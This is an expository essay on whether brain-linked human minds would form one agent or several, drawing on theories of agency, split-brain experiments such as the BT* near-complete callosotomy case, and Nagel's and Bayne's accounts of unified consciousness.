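# Would Tightly Networked Human Minds Form One Agent or Many?

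## What is being asked, and how to count agents

The two halves of a human brain exchange signals through a thick band of nerve fibres, and a person normally acts as a single decision-maker. Philosophers, neuroscientists and a few forecasters have asked what would happen if equally fast and numerous links connected different people's brains. The people might become one agent with one set of goals, or they might remain several agents who know a great deal about each other. Nobody has built such a network, and perhaps nobody will, but the question has drawn a sizeable literature because any answer depends on what makes an ordinary mind one mind.

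Suppose an economist and a physicist both exist as software copies of their former brains, running on one computer. Engineers add connections between the copies until there are as many as between the economist's own two hemispheres. The pairing of economist and physicist comes from *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012), which puts the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the hemispheres, at 200 to 250 million fibres. Some link between a phenomenon in economics and one in physics may be visible only to a person who knows both fields deeply, and neither expert can tell in advance which parts of their knowledge the other needs to hear. Once joined, they might notice the link quickly and with little effort.

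Suppose a physicist and an economist link their minds and find that an equation from physics predicts a certain kind of market crash. The physicist wants to publish it. The economist wants to keep it quiet for a year and trade on it for the benefit of his children. They cannot do both. Perhaps there are no longer two people to disagree, and the pair feels torn between money and reputation as any one person might. Perhaps they agreed on a procedure beforehand and follow it. Or perhaps each is working out what they would lose by cutting the link. The number of connections is the same in all three cases, so it cannot by itself settle whether they are one agent or two.

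The copies in the story are emulations. An emulation is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as that person would, for the same internal reasons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast it with a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Emulations of the economist and the physicist would therefore start with the originals' goals and loyalties. They would also be far easier to connect to each other than living brains. Sotala and Valpola argue that if Albert and Bob ran on the same computer,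 a connection from one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's might not differ in any essential way from a connection between two of Albert's.

### Agents, subjects and persons

An agent is a system whose actions are best explained by one set of beliefs and goals, which it combines to make decisions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for agency: the system has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on the two together. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. The conditions don't require neurons or feelings, so they apply to animals, robots and firms as well as people. To count agents, one looks for separate sets of beliefs and goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for software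 agents, uses much the same rule. One of its hard cases is a program that has started seventeen copies of itself to work on a single job.

A subject of experience is whatever has a first-person point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) opens with a driver at a red light who watches protesters cross while a song plays on the radio. There is something it is like for her to see the protesters and hear the song together, beyond what each experience is like alone. If one person sees the protesters and another person on a different street hears the song, nobody has the two experiences together.

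A person, finally, is a being that can think of itself as itself and answer to others for what it does. Lawyers also apply the word to companies, and moral philosophers often apply it to whatever matters for its own sake. The narrower definition used here concerns accountability and doesn't settle whose interests count.

These counts differ in familiar cases. A company with ten employees may itself be an agent, making eleven agents in total, but few people believe the company feels anything, so there are ten subjects. A newborn baby is a subject but not yet a person in the narrow sense, because it cannot answer for what it does, though it plainly matters morally. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, counts some patients whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut as two agents but one person each.

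The usual reason for denying that a company has experience might not carry over to a network of brains. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018), List argues tentatively that group agents lack consciousness, relying on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system integrates information. Firms lack the dense, fast feedback of a mammal's cortex, but the networked economist and physicist would have it by construction. In his later paper, List accepts that a collective that reproduced those conditions would have at least the potential for experience, though he regards the case as very hypothetical.

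So "one mind or two?" is several questions, and their answers could differ for the linked pair. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* treats the unity of beliefs, desires and intentions as one dimension and the unity of experience as another, each varying by degree. The economist might see through the physicist's eyes and still want the money. Married couples, by contrast, run a household on shared plans without sharing any sensations.

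### Three possible outcomes

The pair could become one agent. A single decision-maker would then weigh the wish to publish against the wish to trade, as one person weighs a career against a family, and there would be no separate member to outvote. Danaher and Petersen describe the extreme form of this, in which the members have "dissolved" into the collective and no one could recover them as separate agents.

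The two could instead form a group agent, a group whose decision procedure yields consistent judgments and choices of its own, while its members remain agents. Courts with several judges work this way, and so do firms. On List's account, the members may quarrel over the group's aims or even fight for control of it, and the group is still an agent so long as observers cannot explain its behaviour without treating it as one. The economist and the physicist would need a standing procedure that covers publication, money and whatever else comes up, and whose decisions are consistent with one another. There would then be three agents, the two members and the pair.

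The last possibility is a coalition, in which several agents with separate goals act together under an arrangement they could break or renegotiate. List gives workers on strike as an example of people who act jointly without creating another agent. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge to promote communism, study the subject more closely, and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They write that the minds "may wish to split" at that point.

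The line between a coalition and a group agent is open to dispute. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk on joint work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, Sebo says that two people out for a walk already form a shared agent, because each intends to walk if the other does. List would require more organisation. His stricter standard is better for counting, because on Sebo's nearly every act of cooperation adds an agent, which makes the count much less informative. But even on List's standard, Sebo is right that agents can exist at several levels at once, so finding one at the level of the pair does not show that the economist and the physicist are no longer agents themselves.

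The differences between these outcomes are also a matter of degree. Danaher and Petersen doubt there is a sharp line between members who jointly form a further agent and members who are no longer separate agents within it. A linked pair might be closer to one outcome on some days and to another on others, or might act as one agent when doing physics and as two when handling money.

### Four tests

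The evidence about linked minds ranges from surgery to theorems, and a common set of questions makes it possible to compare the pieces.

*Do the parts share information?* Philosophers say conscious states have access unity when the same systems can use their contents. The driver at the red light, for example, can report or reason from both what she sees and what she hears. The link would plausibly give the economist and the physicist much of this unity, but it would not make them one agent. Two chess players both see the whole position and still want opposite results. Sotala and Valpola imagine an extreme case in which merged minds have traded nearly all the knowledge and memory they can and differ only in their core preferences.

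*Do the parts' states interact directly in practical reasoning,* the reasoning that ends in a choice? Two mental states interact directly when one affects the other without passing through outward action and perception. Schechter's online summary of *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* illustrates indirect interaction with a hairbrush: she believes that it is under the bed, so she looks there, so she sees it. The belief causes the sight, but only by way of a movement. Ordinary people influence each other only indirectly, since one has to do something that the other perceives. The interaction would be direct if the economist's dread of losing the trade weighed on the physicist's choice before either had put it into words, but indirect if he had to send her a message, however fast it travelled. The question is limited to practical reasoning because a link could carry sights and sounds directly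 between them and still leave each to decide separately. Whether direct interaction deserves this much weight in counting agents is debatable. Schechter developed the argument for it in the case of split-brain patients.

*Is there one set of goals?* A single set of trade-offs would be evidence that two people share one. When money and reputation conflict, for example, the pair would give up one for the other at the same rate, whichever of them faced the choice first. Agreement is not enough, because two parents who want their daughter to recover still have two wishes, and either could outlast the other. Complete harmony is not required, since single human beings hold plenty of contradictory preferences. The essay *Coalitional agency* even describes an individual agent as a collection of goals that bargain with each other and make binding agreements. A contract could also produce a single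 set of trade-offs for as long as both people kept to it, which is one reason to ask a further question.

*Does joint action survive a conflict of interest?* While the economist and the physicist both gain from the link, they may behave the same way whether they are one agent, a group agent or a coalition. Differences show when one of them stands to lose. Sotala and Valpola note that when a group's members also have other aims, each has an incentive to contribute less than he could and hope the others will do the work. The test needs a real conflict and a real chance to leave, because people who can't leave may act together without sharing a will, as two convicts chained together walk in step. If publication would ruin the economist and he could cut the link, but he still helps write the paper, that is some evidence that the two are one agent. It isn't proof, because soldiers die for armies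 while remaining separate agents, and loyalty or habit could explain the economist's help too.

A single agent should pass all four tests. A court passes the goals test only as a whole, because its judges may each give a different answer when asked individually. It also functions without direct interaction. A coalition could share every memory and still break up over money. None of the tests addresses the separate question of how many subjects of experience there are.

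*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) observes that predicting what a group will do requires knowing when to treat it as one agent. If two networked minds form one agent, they should keep to a plan that badly harms one of them, while two agents may bargain, hold back effort or leave. The number of agents also determines whose survival and resources the pair would protect, since nearly any agent has reason to protect its own.

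### Why the evidence is indirect

The obvious experiment is to link two people and ask the four questions about the result, but no one can do it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it, 104 neurons had been fully proofread. No one can link living brains closely enough either. Sotala and Valpola guessed that merging two minds would take at least millions of connections, and the technology they surveyed in 2012 could make hundreds.

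That leaves neighbouring cases. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres, which is roughly the reverse of linking the economist and the physicist. A few twins have been born with joined brains, and some people report having several identities in one brain. Researchers have passed simple signals from one brain to another. Philosophers have analysed imaginary cases of minds fusing, theorists have proved results about when several sets of beliefs and goals reduce to one, and forecasters have tried to predict how emulations would use the ability to link.

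All of these differ from the linked pair in ways that could change the answer. Cutting the corpus callosum separates two halves of a brain that developed together in one body with one past, so what they lose is an uncertain guide to what two strangers would gain. Sotala and Valpola describe a full merger as a split-brain operation in reverse, but they note that the cortex cannot interpret signals from a new source until it has learned what they predict. They expected this learning to take at least days, and more likely months or years, for an artificial extension to a single brain. Theorems hold for any agents that satisfy their assumptions, so applying them here requires showing that brains do.

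## What split-brain experiments found

Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum in some patients with severe epilepsy to keep seizures from spreading between the hemispheres, an operation called a callosotomy. A complete cut results in what is known as a "split brain". Some surgeons have also cut several thinner bundles that join the hemispheres, but the surgery leaves the deeper connections below the cortex intact. If the two hemispheres form one agent because the corpus callosum connects them, cutting it should leave two agents.

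Doctors at first believed that the operation had almost no effect on the mind. The neurologist Akelaitis examined patients in the 1940s and found very little. Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, gives two likely reasons: the surgeon had probably not cut all the way through, and Akelaitis's tests did not separate the hemispheres. Tests on Bill Jenkins, who had the operation in 1962, showed why separating them was important. A psychologist asked him to copy a pattern with coloured blocks, and he scored zero using both hands. Two researchers in the room, Joseph Bogen and Michael Gazzaniga, suggested that he use one hand at a time, and he copied the patterns successfully with his left hand alone. The psychologist saw no point in this and went back to the standard procedure, because he wanted to know what Jenkins could do as a whole, while Bogen and Gazzaniga were interested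 in his right hemisphere.

### Testing one hemisphere at a time

Such tests depend on how the nerves cross over. Visual information from the left of where a person is looking goes first to the right hemisphere, and information from the right goes first to the left hemisphere. This is true of each eye, so covering one eye does not restrict what the person sees to one hemisphere. Fine touch also crosses over, so the left hemisphere receives what the right hand feels. It also controls most of what that hand does and, in most people, produces speech. An intact corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres so quickly that nobody notices this division in daily life.

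An experimenter uses these crossings twice in each trial. The patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, and a word or picture appears to one side of it for perhaps a tenth of a second. He has no time to turn his eyes, so the stimulus goes to one hemisphere. The experimenter then asks for an answer that comes mainly from one hemisphere, either in speech or by pointing with a particular hand. In an uncrossed trial, the hemisphere that receives the stimulus also produces the answer. In a crossed trial, the information has to get from one hemisphere to the other. Patients who do well on uncrossed trials and fail on crossed ones have a disconnection syndrome. Without the uncrossed trials, an experimenter could not tell a broken connection from poor eyesight or a misunderstood instruction.

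Schechter describes a typical trial in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*. The word KEY flashes on the left of the screen and RING on the right. Asked what he saw, the patient says "ring". He denies having seen anything on the left, or says he doesn't know what it was. He then looks freely at a set of pictures that includes a key, a ring and a keyring, and the experimenter asks him to point to the thing he saw named. He points to the ring with his right hand and to the key with his left. He does not choose the keyring with either hand, and if asked whether the two words were the same, he has to guess.

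The patient can still arrive at the word "key" indirectly. He watches his left hand point to the picture, and because the sight reaches both hemispheres, he can say what the picture shows. He may even work out that KEY must have been the word on the left. The information has passed between the hemispheres by indirect interaction, through a movement and the sight of it, much as it would between two people sitting side by side.

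The trial mainly concerns which information each hemisphere has, though it is famous as evidence of two minds. The patient does what the experimenter asked whichever hand he uses, so the trial gives no evidence of two sets of goals.

### What stays joined after the cut

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients seem ordinary. They report feeling unchanged, and their friends and relatives treat each patient as one person. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by people on both sides of the main dispute, adds that nobody has observed the patients' everyday behaviour in much detail.

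Laboratory tests also find more unity than the KEY and RING trial would suggest. Patients can report that a light flashed, and where, anywhere in their field of view. They can respond with either hand or in words, and according to de Haan and colleagues this has been true of every patient tested. They can also judge whether two slanted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. If a dot appears on one side and then another appears nearby on the other, they can tell whether the pair looks like one moving dot. Yet Corballis (2010) reports that split-brain patients cannot match digits, letters, colours, sizes or levels of brightness across the midline. A patient may therefore know that something appeared at the upper left but be unable to say what it was.

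Emotion crosses over too, at least in a coarse form. *An information integration theory of consciousness* mentions emotional arousal as something the hemispheres seem to share, probably because structures below the cortex feed into both. This could matter for agency because a fright that reaches both hemispheres may push them towards the same action, even if only one received the picture that caused it.

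Researchers explain the remaining unity in three ways, and all three may be partly right. The simplest explanation is that information still travels below the cortex. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends signals to both. De Haan and colleagues also cite brain scans of patients in which painful stimulation of one hand activated a touch area in both hemispheres.

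Another explanation is that one hemisphere can move both arms. Control of the fingers mostly crosses over, but both hemispheres have some control of each upper arm, which may be enough for pointing. A patient could then point with the "wrong" hand without any information passing between the hemispheres. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes how this misled experimenters working with a patient known as J.W. They showed the word ARROW to one hemisphere and BOW to the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the two ideas. When they showed HOT and DOG, he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, not a hot dog. The hemispheres had apparently taken turns guiding the same hand. De Haan and colleagues consider it unsettled how much one hemisphere alone can do with the hand on its own side.

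The remaining explanation is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere passes information to the other through the patient's own movements. In a crude case, a patient might use his left forefinger to trace the letters C-A-T on the back of his right hand, where his left hemisphere can feel them. Cues can also be tiny movements of the eyes or face that an observer would miss. Volz and colleagues describe a patient, L.B., who could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left. His response time increased at a steady rate with the size of the digit. He admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

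Which explanation is right affects how many agents we should count. If information passes between the hemispheres below the cortex, they interact directly, as the economist and the physicist would over a fast link. Cross-cueing is a kind of signalling, which separate agents can also do. But some cases are hard to classify. Nobody knows whether L.B.'s counting reached his left hemisphere through faint muscle movements or by a nerve route deep in the brain.

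### Two patients who could answer with either hand

The psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged the textbook account in *Split brain (2017)*. They ran five experiments with two patients whose cuts were complete. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*, explains that a picture or shape appeared on one or both sides of a screen, and the patient located it, identified it or compared it with another. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare things across the midline. But they recognised location, orientation and identity well above chance on both sides, and it made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. Pinto's team also asked them how confident they were, to check whether they had consciously seen the stimulus, and the result was the same on the trials where they felt sure. The team concluded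 that the cut divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

De Haan and colleagues describe an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers showed patients composite faces, with half of one person's face on the left and half of another's on the right. When patients had to name the face, they mostly went by the right half, but when they had to pick out a matching face, they mostly went by the left half, whichever hand they used.

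The neurologist Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that cross-cueing could produce Pinto's results without a single, unified perceiver. Volz and colleagues later argued that a glance can signal where something is, but that signalling what it is is much harder. They read one of Pinto's experiments as showing this pattern, because location got across on crossed trials but identity did not. Pinto's team countered that the patient had responded by hand about as fast on crossed trials as on uncrossed ones, which left little time for cueing. Volz and colleagues answered that years of practice could have made cueing very fast, since anyone who walks or drives must react promptly to obstacles on either side.

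They also asked for reaction times from the experiments with spoken answers, which Pinto's team had not reported. The request is fair, because control of the same-side arm cannot explain a spoken answer, and a delay would suggest cueing. L.B. and another patient had taken 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name one of two numbers when it appeared on the left. Still, experiments can't easily rule out cueing that is invisible, well practised and nearly instant, and the faster the cueing is, the less it differs from an ordinary connection.

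Volz and colleagues also have positive evidence for two separate streams of perception. In one experiment, patients found a target in a crowded display about twice as fast when the display was spread over both sides as when it was all on one side, as though two searches were running at once. People with intact brains were no faster when the display was spread out. Pinto, Villa and colleagues still conclude in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified.

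Even if Pinto is right, the results are weaker evidence for a single agent than they seem. Each task had one correct answer, so two agents who both wanted to please the experimenter would have behaved like one. De Haan and colleagues accept that unified responses fit either two agents who synchronise their actions or one agent whose experience is poorly integrated, like a film with the sound out of step. Both patients also had the surgery decades before the tests, and according to Discover, Pinto's team allowed that the patients' brains might have reconnected the hemispheres since then.

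### One centimetre of fibres

The best evidence on how little connection is enough comes from a man known as BT\*. His surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but had to stop because a nearby artery was becoming congested. This left about a centimetre intact at the back, in the part called the splenium. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared him with three patients whose cuts were complete. BT\* passed every task, although the team had expected him to pass only those that involved sight, because anatomists usually associate the splenium with vision.

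In one task the patient looked at the experimenter's nose and said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up to one side. In another, the experimenter touched a finger of the blindfolded patient, who then indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. In a third, the patient felt an unseen object, such as a spoon, and named it. The table gives correct answers out of the number of trials, with the uncrossed score before the crossed score.

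| Task | BT\* (splenium left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers on the right, then the left | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/5, 2/5 | 3/3, 0/3 | no result |
| Locating a touch on the same hand, then the other | 10/10, 10/10 | 7/8, 3/8 | 26/26, 4/30 | 3/4, 0/3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand, then the left | 5/5, 4/5 | 5/5, 3/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 4/5, 1/5 |

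BT\* could also say whether the numbers of fingers on his two sides were the same, and was right 9 times out of 10. NR was right 4 times out of 10, and guessing would average 5. TJ attempted only one object with her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing in it, although she had no trouble locating touches within that hand. She could not arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand, and she blamed her eyesight. She then switched to her left hand and copied five patterns out of six.

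Some of these comparisons rest on very few trials. NR named three of five objects with his left hand, which counted as chance under the team's statistical rule, while BT\* named four of five, which counted as success. NR also did well with either hand on the blocks and on gestures to spoken commands, perhaps because he had practised or because both his hemispheres can handle such tasks. The touch results are much more convincing. TJ scored 26 out of 26 with one hand and 4 out of 30 across hands, which cannot plausibly be luck, and BT\* made no mistakes in either condition.

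The patients also differed in how long they had to recover before testing. The team first tested BT\* 70 months after his operation and gave him the full set of tests at about 87 months. For the others the interval was 34 months (TJ), 26 months (LJ) and only 6 months (NR). Bekir and colleagues think BT\*'s brain probably reorganised itself around the surviving fibres. In an earlier study, patients who also kept only the splenium did show some disconnection when tested within about six months of surgery. But nobody tested BT\* that early, so he may never have had a disconnection syndrome. Bekir and colleagues also suggest that the brain may be unable to reorganise if the amount of surviving tissue is below some threshold, as it may have been in one earlier patient.

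BT\*'s case weakens the idea that routes below the cortex explain split-brain unity. Those routes were intact in all four patients, but only BT\* passed every test. In the other three, they had not made up for the loss of the corpus callosum by the time of testing.

A companion study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, October 2025), used brain imaging to measure functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in different regions rises and falls together. Volz, a member of the team, reports that they had expected a partial cut to disrupt only the networks that relied on the severed fibres. Complete cuts disrupted coordination between the hemispheres across the brain, but coordination remained widespread after partial cuts, even with only a centimetre of splenium left. According to the psychologist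 Michael Miller, another member of the team, some of BT\*'s networks seemed to follow an unusual route from the front of the brain to the back, possibly crossing over on the surviving strip (Fernandez, *New findings in split-brain science*, 2025). Regions may therefore coordinate their activity without being directly connected.

This is encouraging for anyone planning to link two brains, because it suggests that the number of connections need not approach the 250 million or so in an intact corpus callosum, and that a link in one place might serve regions far from it. But the studies do not give a minimum number of fibres. Bekir and colleagues traced fibres only to make illustrations and did not measure how many had survived. Even one per cent of 250 million is 2.5 million, which is thousands of times more than the hundreds of connections possible with the technology that Sotala and Valpola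 surveyed.

Miller suggested to Fernandez that a critical section at the back of the brain may be all that a unified conscious experience requires. Bekir and colleagues tested something narrower. They define functional unity as the absence of a disconnection syndrome, so BT\*'s case shows that information can cross a small remnant of fibres. The fibres he lost include those at the front, which join the prefrontal areas on the two sides. These areas are heavily involved in planning and choice, and Bekir and colleagues concede that their tasks may have been insensitive to what the front fibres do. BT\*'s hemispheres clearly share information, but no one has published a test of whether they settle conflicts between goals as an intact brain does.

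### Do the hemispheres want different things?

Some critics of the two-minds view argued that the question depends on goals. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) reports the neuroscientist Donald MacKay's view that nobody should call a split brain a split mind until someone showed that each half had its own way of valuing events and setting goals. There is far less evidence on this point than on perception.

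The most vivid reports concern conflict between the hands. Schechter mentions patients whose left hand undid the shirt they were trying to button, pushed away the paper they were reading, or took items they did not intend to buy off a supermarket shelf. These conflicts are most common in the first weeks or months after surgery, though some patients continue to complain of them. A movement can interfere with one plan without serving another, as when someone with an intact brain absent-mindedly puts the milk away in a cupboard, so these incidents could look like a clash of wills without being one. Persistence would be better evidence of a second goal. If a patient put the item back and his left hand reached for it again, then found a way round an obstacle to get it, a slip would no longer explain the behaviour.

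LeDoux and colleagues could use a more direct method with an unusual patient, P.S. The boy's right hemisphere could not produce speech, but it understood a good deal of language and could spell out answers with Scrabble letters. The examiner asked a question aloud with some words replaced by "blank", such as "Who blank?", and flashed the missing words, "are you", on the left of the screen. P.S. could not say what had flashed, so his left hemisphere evidently lacked the full question. His left hand, with occasional help from the right, spelled "Paul", his name. He spelled "Liz" for his favourite girl and "car" for his favourite hobby in the same way.

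P.S. gave different answers to two questions depending on which hemisphere answered. When his right hemisphere was asked what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race". Aloud, he often said he would be a draftsman, and shortly after the session he said again, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess." Asked about his mood, he spelled "good" when the question went to his right hemisphere and "silly" when it later went to his left.

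The team also had P.S. rate words by pointing to a number, with each word shown to one hemisphere at a time. On the first test, which used sixteen words and a scale from good to bad, ratings from the right hemisphere were consistently more negative. About a month later he rated sixteen words of personal significance on a scale from "like very much" to "dislike very much". The two hemispheres' ratings were identical for twelve words and differed by more than one step only for "dope". LeDoux and colleagues report that P.S. was difficult to manage on the day of the first test and calm and pleasant on the day of the second.

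LeDoux and colleagues concluded that each of P.S.'s hemispheres had its own system for evaluating events and setting priorities. The experiment shows that his right hemisphere could produce personal answers without the left receiving the question, but it is weaker evidence that he had two sets of goals. P.S. could have liked the idea of racing cars and still expected to become a draftsman, and many people with intact brains would give both answers on different days. A person can also feel both "good" and "silly." The answers had no consequences, so P.S. never had to give up one ambition for the other. They also stress that P.S. was exceptional, because no other split-brain patient then known had so much language in the right hemisphere.

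MacKay and Valerie MacKay looked for two wills by having the halves of a patient's brain play a game. As de Haan and colleagues describe the 1982 experiment, a digit appeared on the left of the screen, where only the right hemisphere of the patient, known as Joe, received it. Joe guessed the digit aloud, which drew on his left hemisphere, and pointed up or down with his left hand to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower. He managed to say the right number this way. The game looks like a conversation between two agents, though de Haan and colleagues offer another reading, in which Joe knew the answer all along and the game helped him find the word.

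The MacKays did not think they had found two wills. They distinguished pursuing a goal from judging which goals to pursue, and thought a split brain might be double only in the first respect. Joe's hemispheres could exchange information and even instructions, but the MacKays saw no sign that each had its own priorities. However, a guessing game is a poor test for separate priorities, because both halves succeed or fail together. To see whether the halves would bargain, an experimenter would need to offer each a reward that meant a loss for the other, and let either one refuse to play. The economist and the physicist face that sort of choice when they disagree about publishing.

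The evidence on goals consists of some household anecdotes, one boy's spelling and ratings, and a game with one man. De Haan and colleagues propose a better experiment. A patient would choose freely among four options and show his choice by imagining something specific, such as an activity, while a scanner read the imagery from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres' choices were regularly unrelated, that would be strong evidence against a single decision-maker. Even then, two decision-makers might share every goal, just as two business partners with the same goals might pick different lottery numbers. There may not be much time left to run the experiment. Pinto told the University of Amsterdam that the number of split-brain patients was falling rapidly.

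### From cutting a link to making one

All these hemispheres grew up joined, and the cut did not remove what they already had in common. LeDoux and colleagues were not surprised that P.S.'s hemispheres mostly agreed about his family and his girlfriend, since both hemispheres had lived the same life. Some of the agreement after a complete cut must therefore come from a shared past rather than the corpus callosum, and the economist and the physicist have no shared past.

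The same problem limits what BT\*'s case can show about linking strangers. For 22 years his hemispheres had a full set of connections, and each developed while receiving signals from the other. When he lost most of those connections, the surviving centimetre only had to maintain coordination that already existed, whereas a link between two strangers' brains would have to establish it. BT\* was first tested almost six years after his operation, so his case does not show how quickly even a brain with this history can adapt. Miller suspects that most of the change happens in the first year, and his team has begun to follow patients over time.

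Bekir and colleagues note that people born without a corpus callosum often have no disconnection syndrome, although they lack the whole structure and BT\* lacks only most of it. Their brains probably developed around other routes from the start. BT\*'s brain grew up with the whole structure and later managed with a small part of it. Connecting the economist and the physicist would be different, because their brains would already be complete and used to working alone.

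## How many minds and agents a split brain contains

In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one self into two, just as a worm cut in half becomes two worms. William McDougall, a British psychologist who believed in something like a soul, expected consciousness to stay whole. Schechter recounts in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* that, to demonstrate this, McDougall asked to have his corpus callosum cut by a colleague if he ever became incurably ill, but the operation never took place. Surgeons have since performed it on many people with epilepsy, and philosophers who accept the same experimental findings still disagree about how many minds the patients have.

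### Nagel's five hypotheses

Much of the debate goes back to Nagel's *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971). He considered five descriptions of a split-brain patient and found a fault in each.

1. *The patient has one mind, in the left hemisphere, and nothing in the right hemisphere is conscious.* Nagel replied that if someone lost his left hemisphere altogether, we would not say he had become an automaton. It seems arbitrary to deny that the right hemisphere is conscious just because the left is working beside it.
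2. *The patient has one mind, in the left hemisphere, and the right has conscious states that belong to no mind.* This runs into the same difficulty, because a person with only a right hemisphere would have a mind as well as stray experiences.
3. *The patient has two minds, and only one of them can talk.* Nagel thought that patients' everyday behaviour was too well coordinated for this.
4. *The patient has one badly integrated mind that draws on both hemispheres.* Nagel assumed that anyone who is conscious of two things at once can notice simple relations between them, such as whether two colours match. Split-brain patients often can't.
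5. *The patient has one mind in daily life and two during experiments.* But nothing in the patient's physiology changes when an experiment starts, as Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, points out. The second mind would come and go only because it was convenient for the theory.

Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits split-brain patients. He found this disturbing because we count people, including ourselves, in whole numbers, and he doubted that we could stop.

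Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, treats counting minds as a tool, so a split-brain patient might be one mind for some purposes and two for others, with no single correct count. A receptionist booking the patient's appointment needs to count one, while an experimenter predicting what each hand will pick may do better counting two. Schechter doubts that this is enough, because we may be unable to think about experiences and decisions without assigning them to somebody. Salisbury's approach is attractive for agents, because we count agents by asking what best explains behaviour, and the best explanation may differ between a shopping trip and a laboratory trial. The approach is harder to accept for experiences, because the number of beings who feel a pain does not seem to depend on why someone is asking.

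### One stream that changes sides

Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, defends the idea that split-brain patients have a single, fully unified consciousness. In his "switch model", the hemispheres take turns contributing to one stream of experience. A patient who sees KEY on the left and RING on the right is conscious of only one word at a time, but his attention moves between them so quickly that he seems to be aware of both.

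The main evidence comes from the psychologist Jerre Levy and her colleagues, who showed patients composite faces and other divided pictures. On the vast majority of trials, the patients gave one answer and showed no sign, in words or facial expression, that the other hemisphere disagreed. Levy at first concluded that each hemisphere had seen its own half of the picture. She later decided that the silent hemisphere had not consciously seen anything, because it did not protest. Bayne also cites a study of six patients who could report digits or dots on either side alone but missed many of them when there were items to report on both sides. He suggests that systems below the cortex, which the surgery leaves intact, direct consciousness to one hemisphere or the other.

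If patients' experience kept changing in this way, one would expect them to notice, but they rarely report such changes. Bayne replies that brain damage can also keep patients from noticing its effects. He cites patients whose brain damage made them ignore the left side of space. When researchers asked them to imagine standing in the cathedral square in Milan, they left out the buildings on their left. When asked to imagine the view from the opposite end, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just described, and the contradiction didn't trouble them.

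A more serious problem for Bayne's model is that it is unclear why the hemispheres would have to take turns. Salisbury observes that ordinary conscious experience seems to draw on several brain regions at once, and sees no reason why cutting the corpus callosum would end that. The visual search experiments, in which patients seemed to run two searches at once, are also not what we would expect if the hemispheres took turns. They don't refute Bayne, though, because some of the searching could be unconscious.

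Even if Bayne is right about consciousness, there could still be two agents. Each hemisphere might act on its own priorities when its turn came, like two people who share a telephone and have to speak one at a time. Bayne also cites one research team's conclusion that the separated hemispheres could not select movements independently at the same moment. This matters more for agency because it suggests that some part of choosing remains shared, though the shared part could be a mechanism that two agents take turns using rather than a single agent.

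### Partial unity

The philosopher Michael Lockwood proposed that a patient's experience might be only partly unified. Suppose a loud noise frightens a patient just as KEY and RING appear. The patient might experience KEY together with the fright, and the fright together with RING, without experiencing KEY and RING together. He would then have neither one complete stream of consciousness nor two separate ones.

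Bayne concedes that the experimental data fit this picture better than two completely separate streams. Some patients with a partial cut can compare shapes held in their two hands, and can compare a shape in either hand with one they see on the same side. They cannot compare a shape seen on the left with one seen on the right. Information is therefore connected at each step from left vision to left hand to right hand to right vision, but not between left and right vision.

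Such results concern what patients can report and compare, and drawing conclusions about what they experience requires a further inference. The philosopher Susan Hurley suggested that partial unity might explain why three patients could judge which of two things on opposite sides was higher, but not whether the two were the same. Marcel (1994) objected that these results may have little to do with consciousness. People can make some correct judgements without being aware of what those judgements are based on.

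Bayne can hardly conceive of partial unity, because it seems to him that if two experiences are each felt together with a third, they must be felt together with each other. He admits that some people don't share this intuition. He rejects the usual complaint that nobody can imagine what partial unity would be like, since nobody can imagine being a bat either and bats may still have experiences.

Our inability to imagine a partly unified mind from the inside is not a good reason to think such minds are impossible. When we try to imagine one, we try to form one overall experience that includes everything in it. A partly unified mind has no such experience, so the attempt would fail whether or not such minds are possible.

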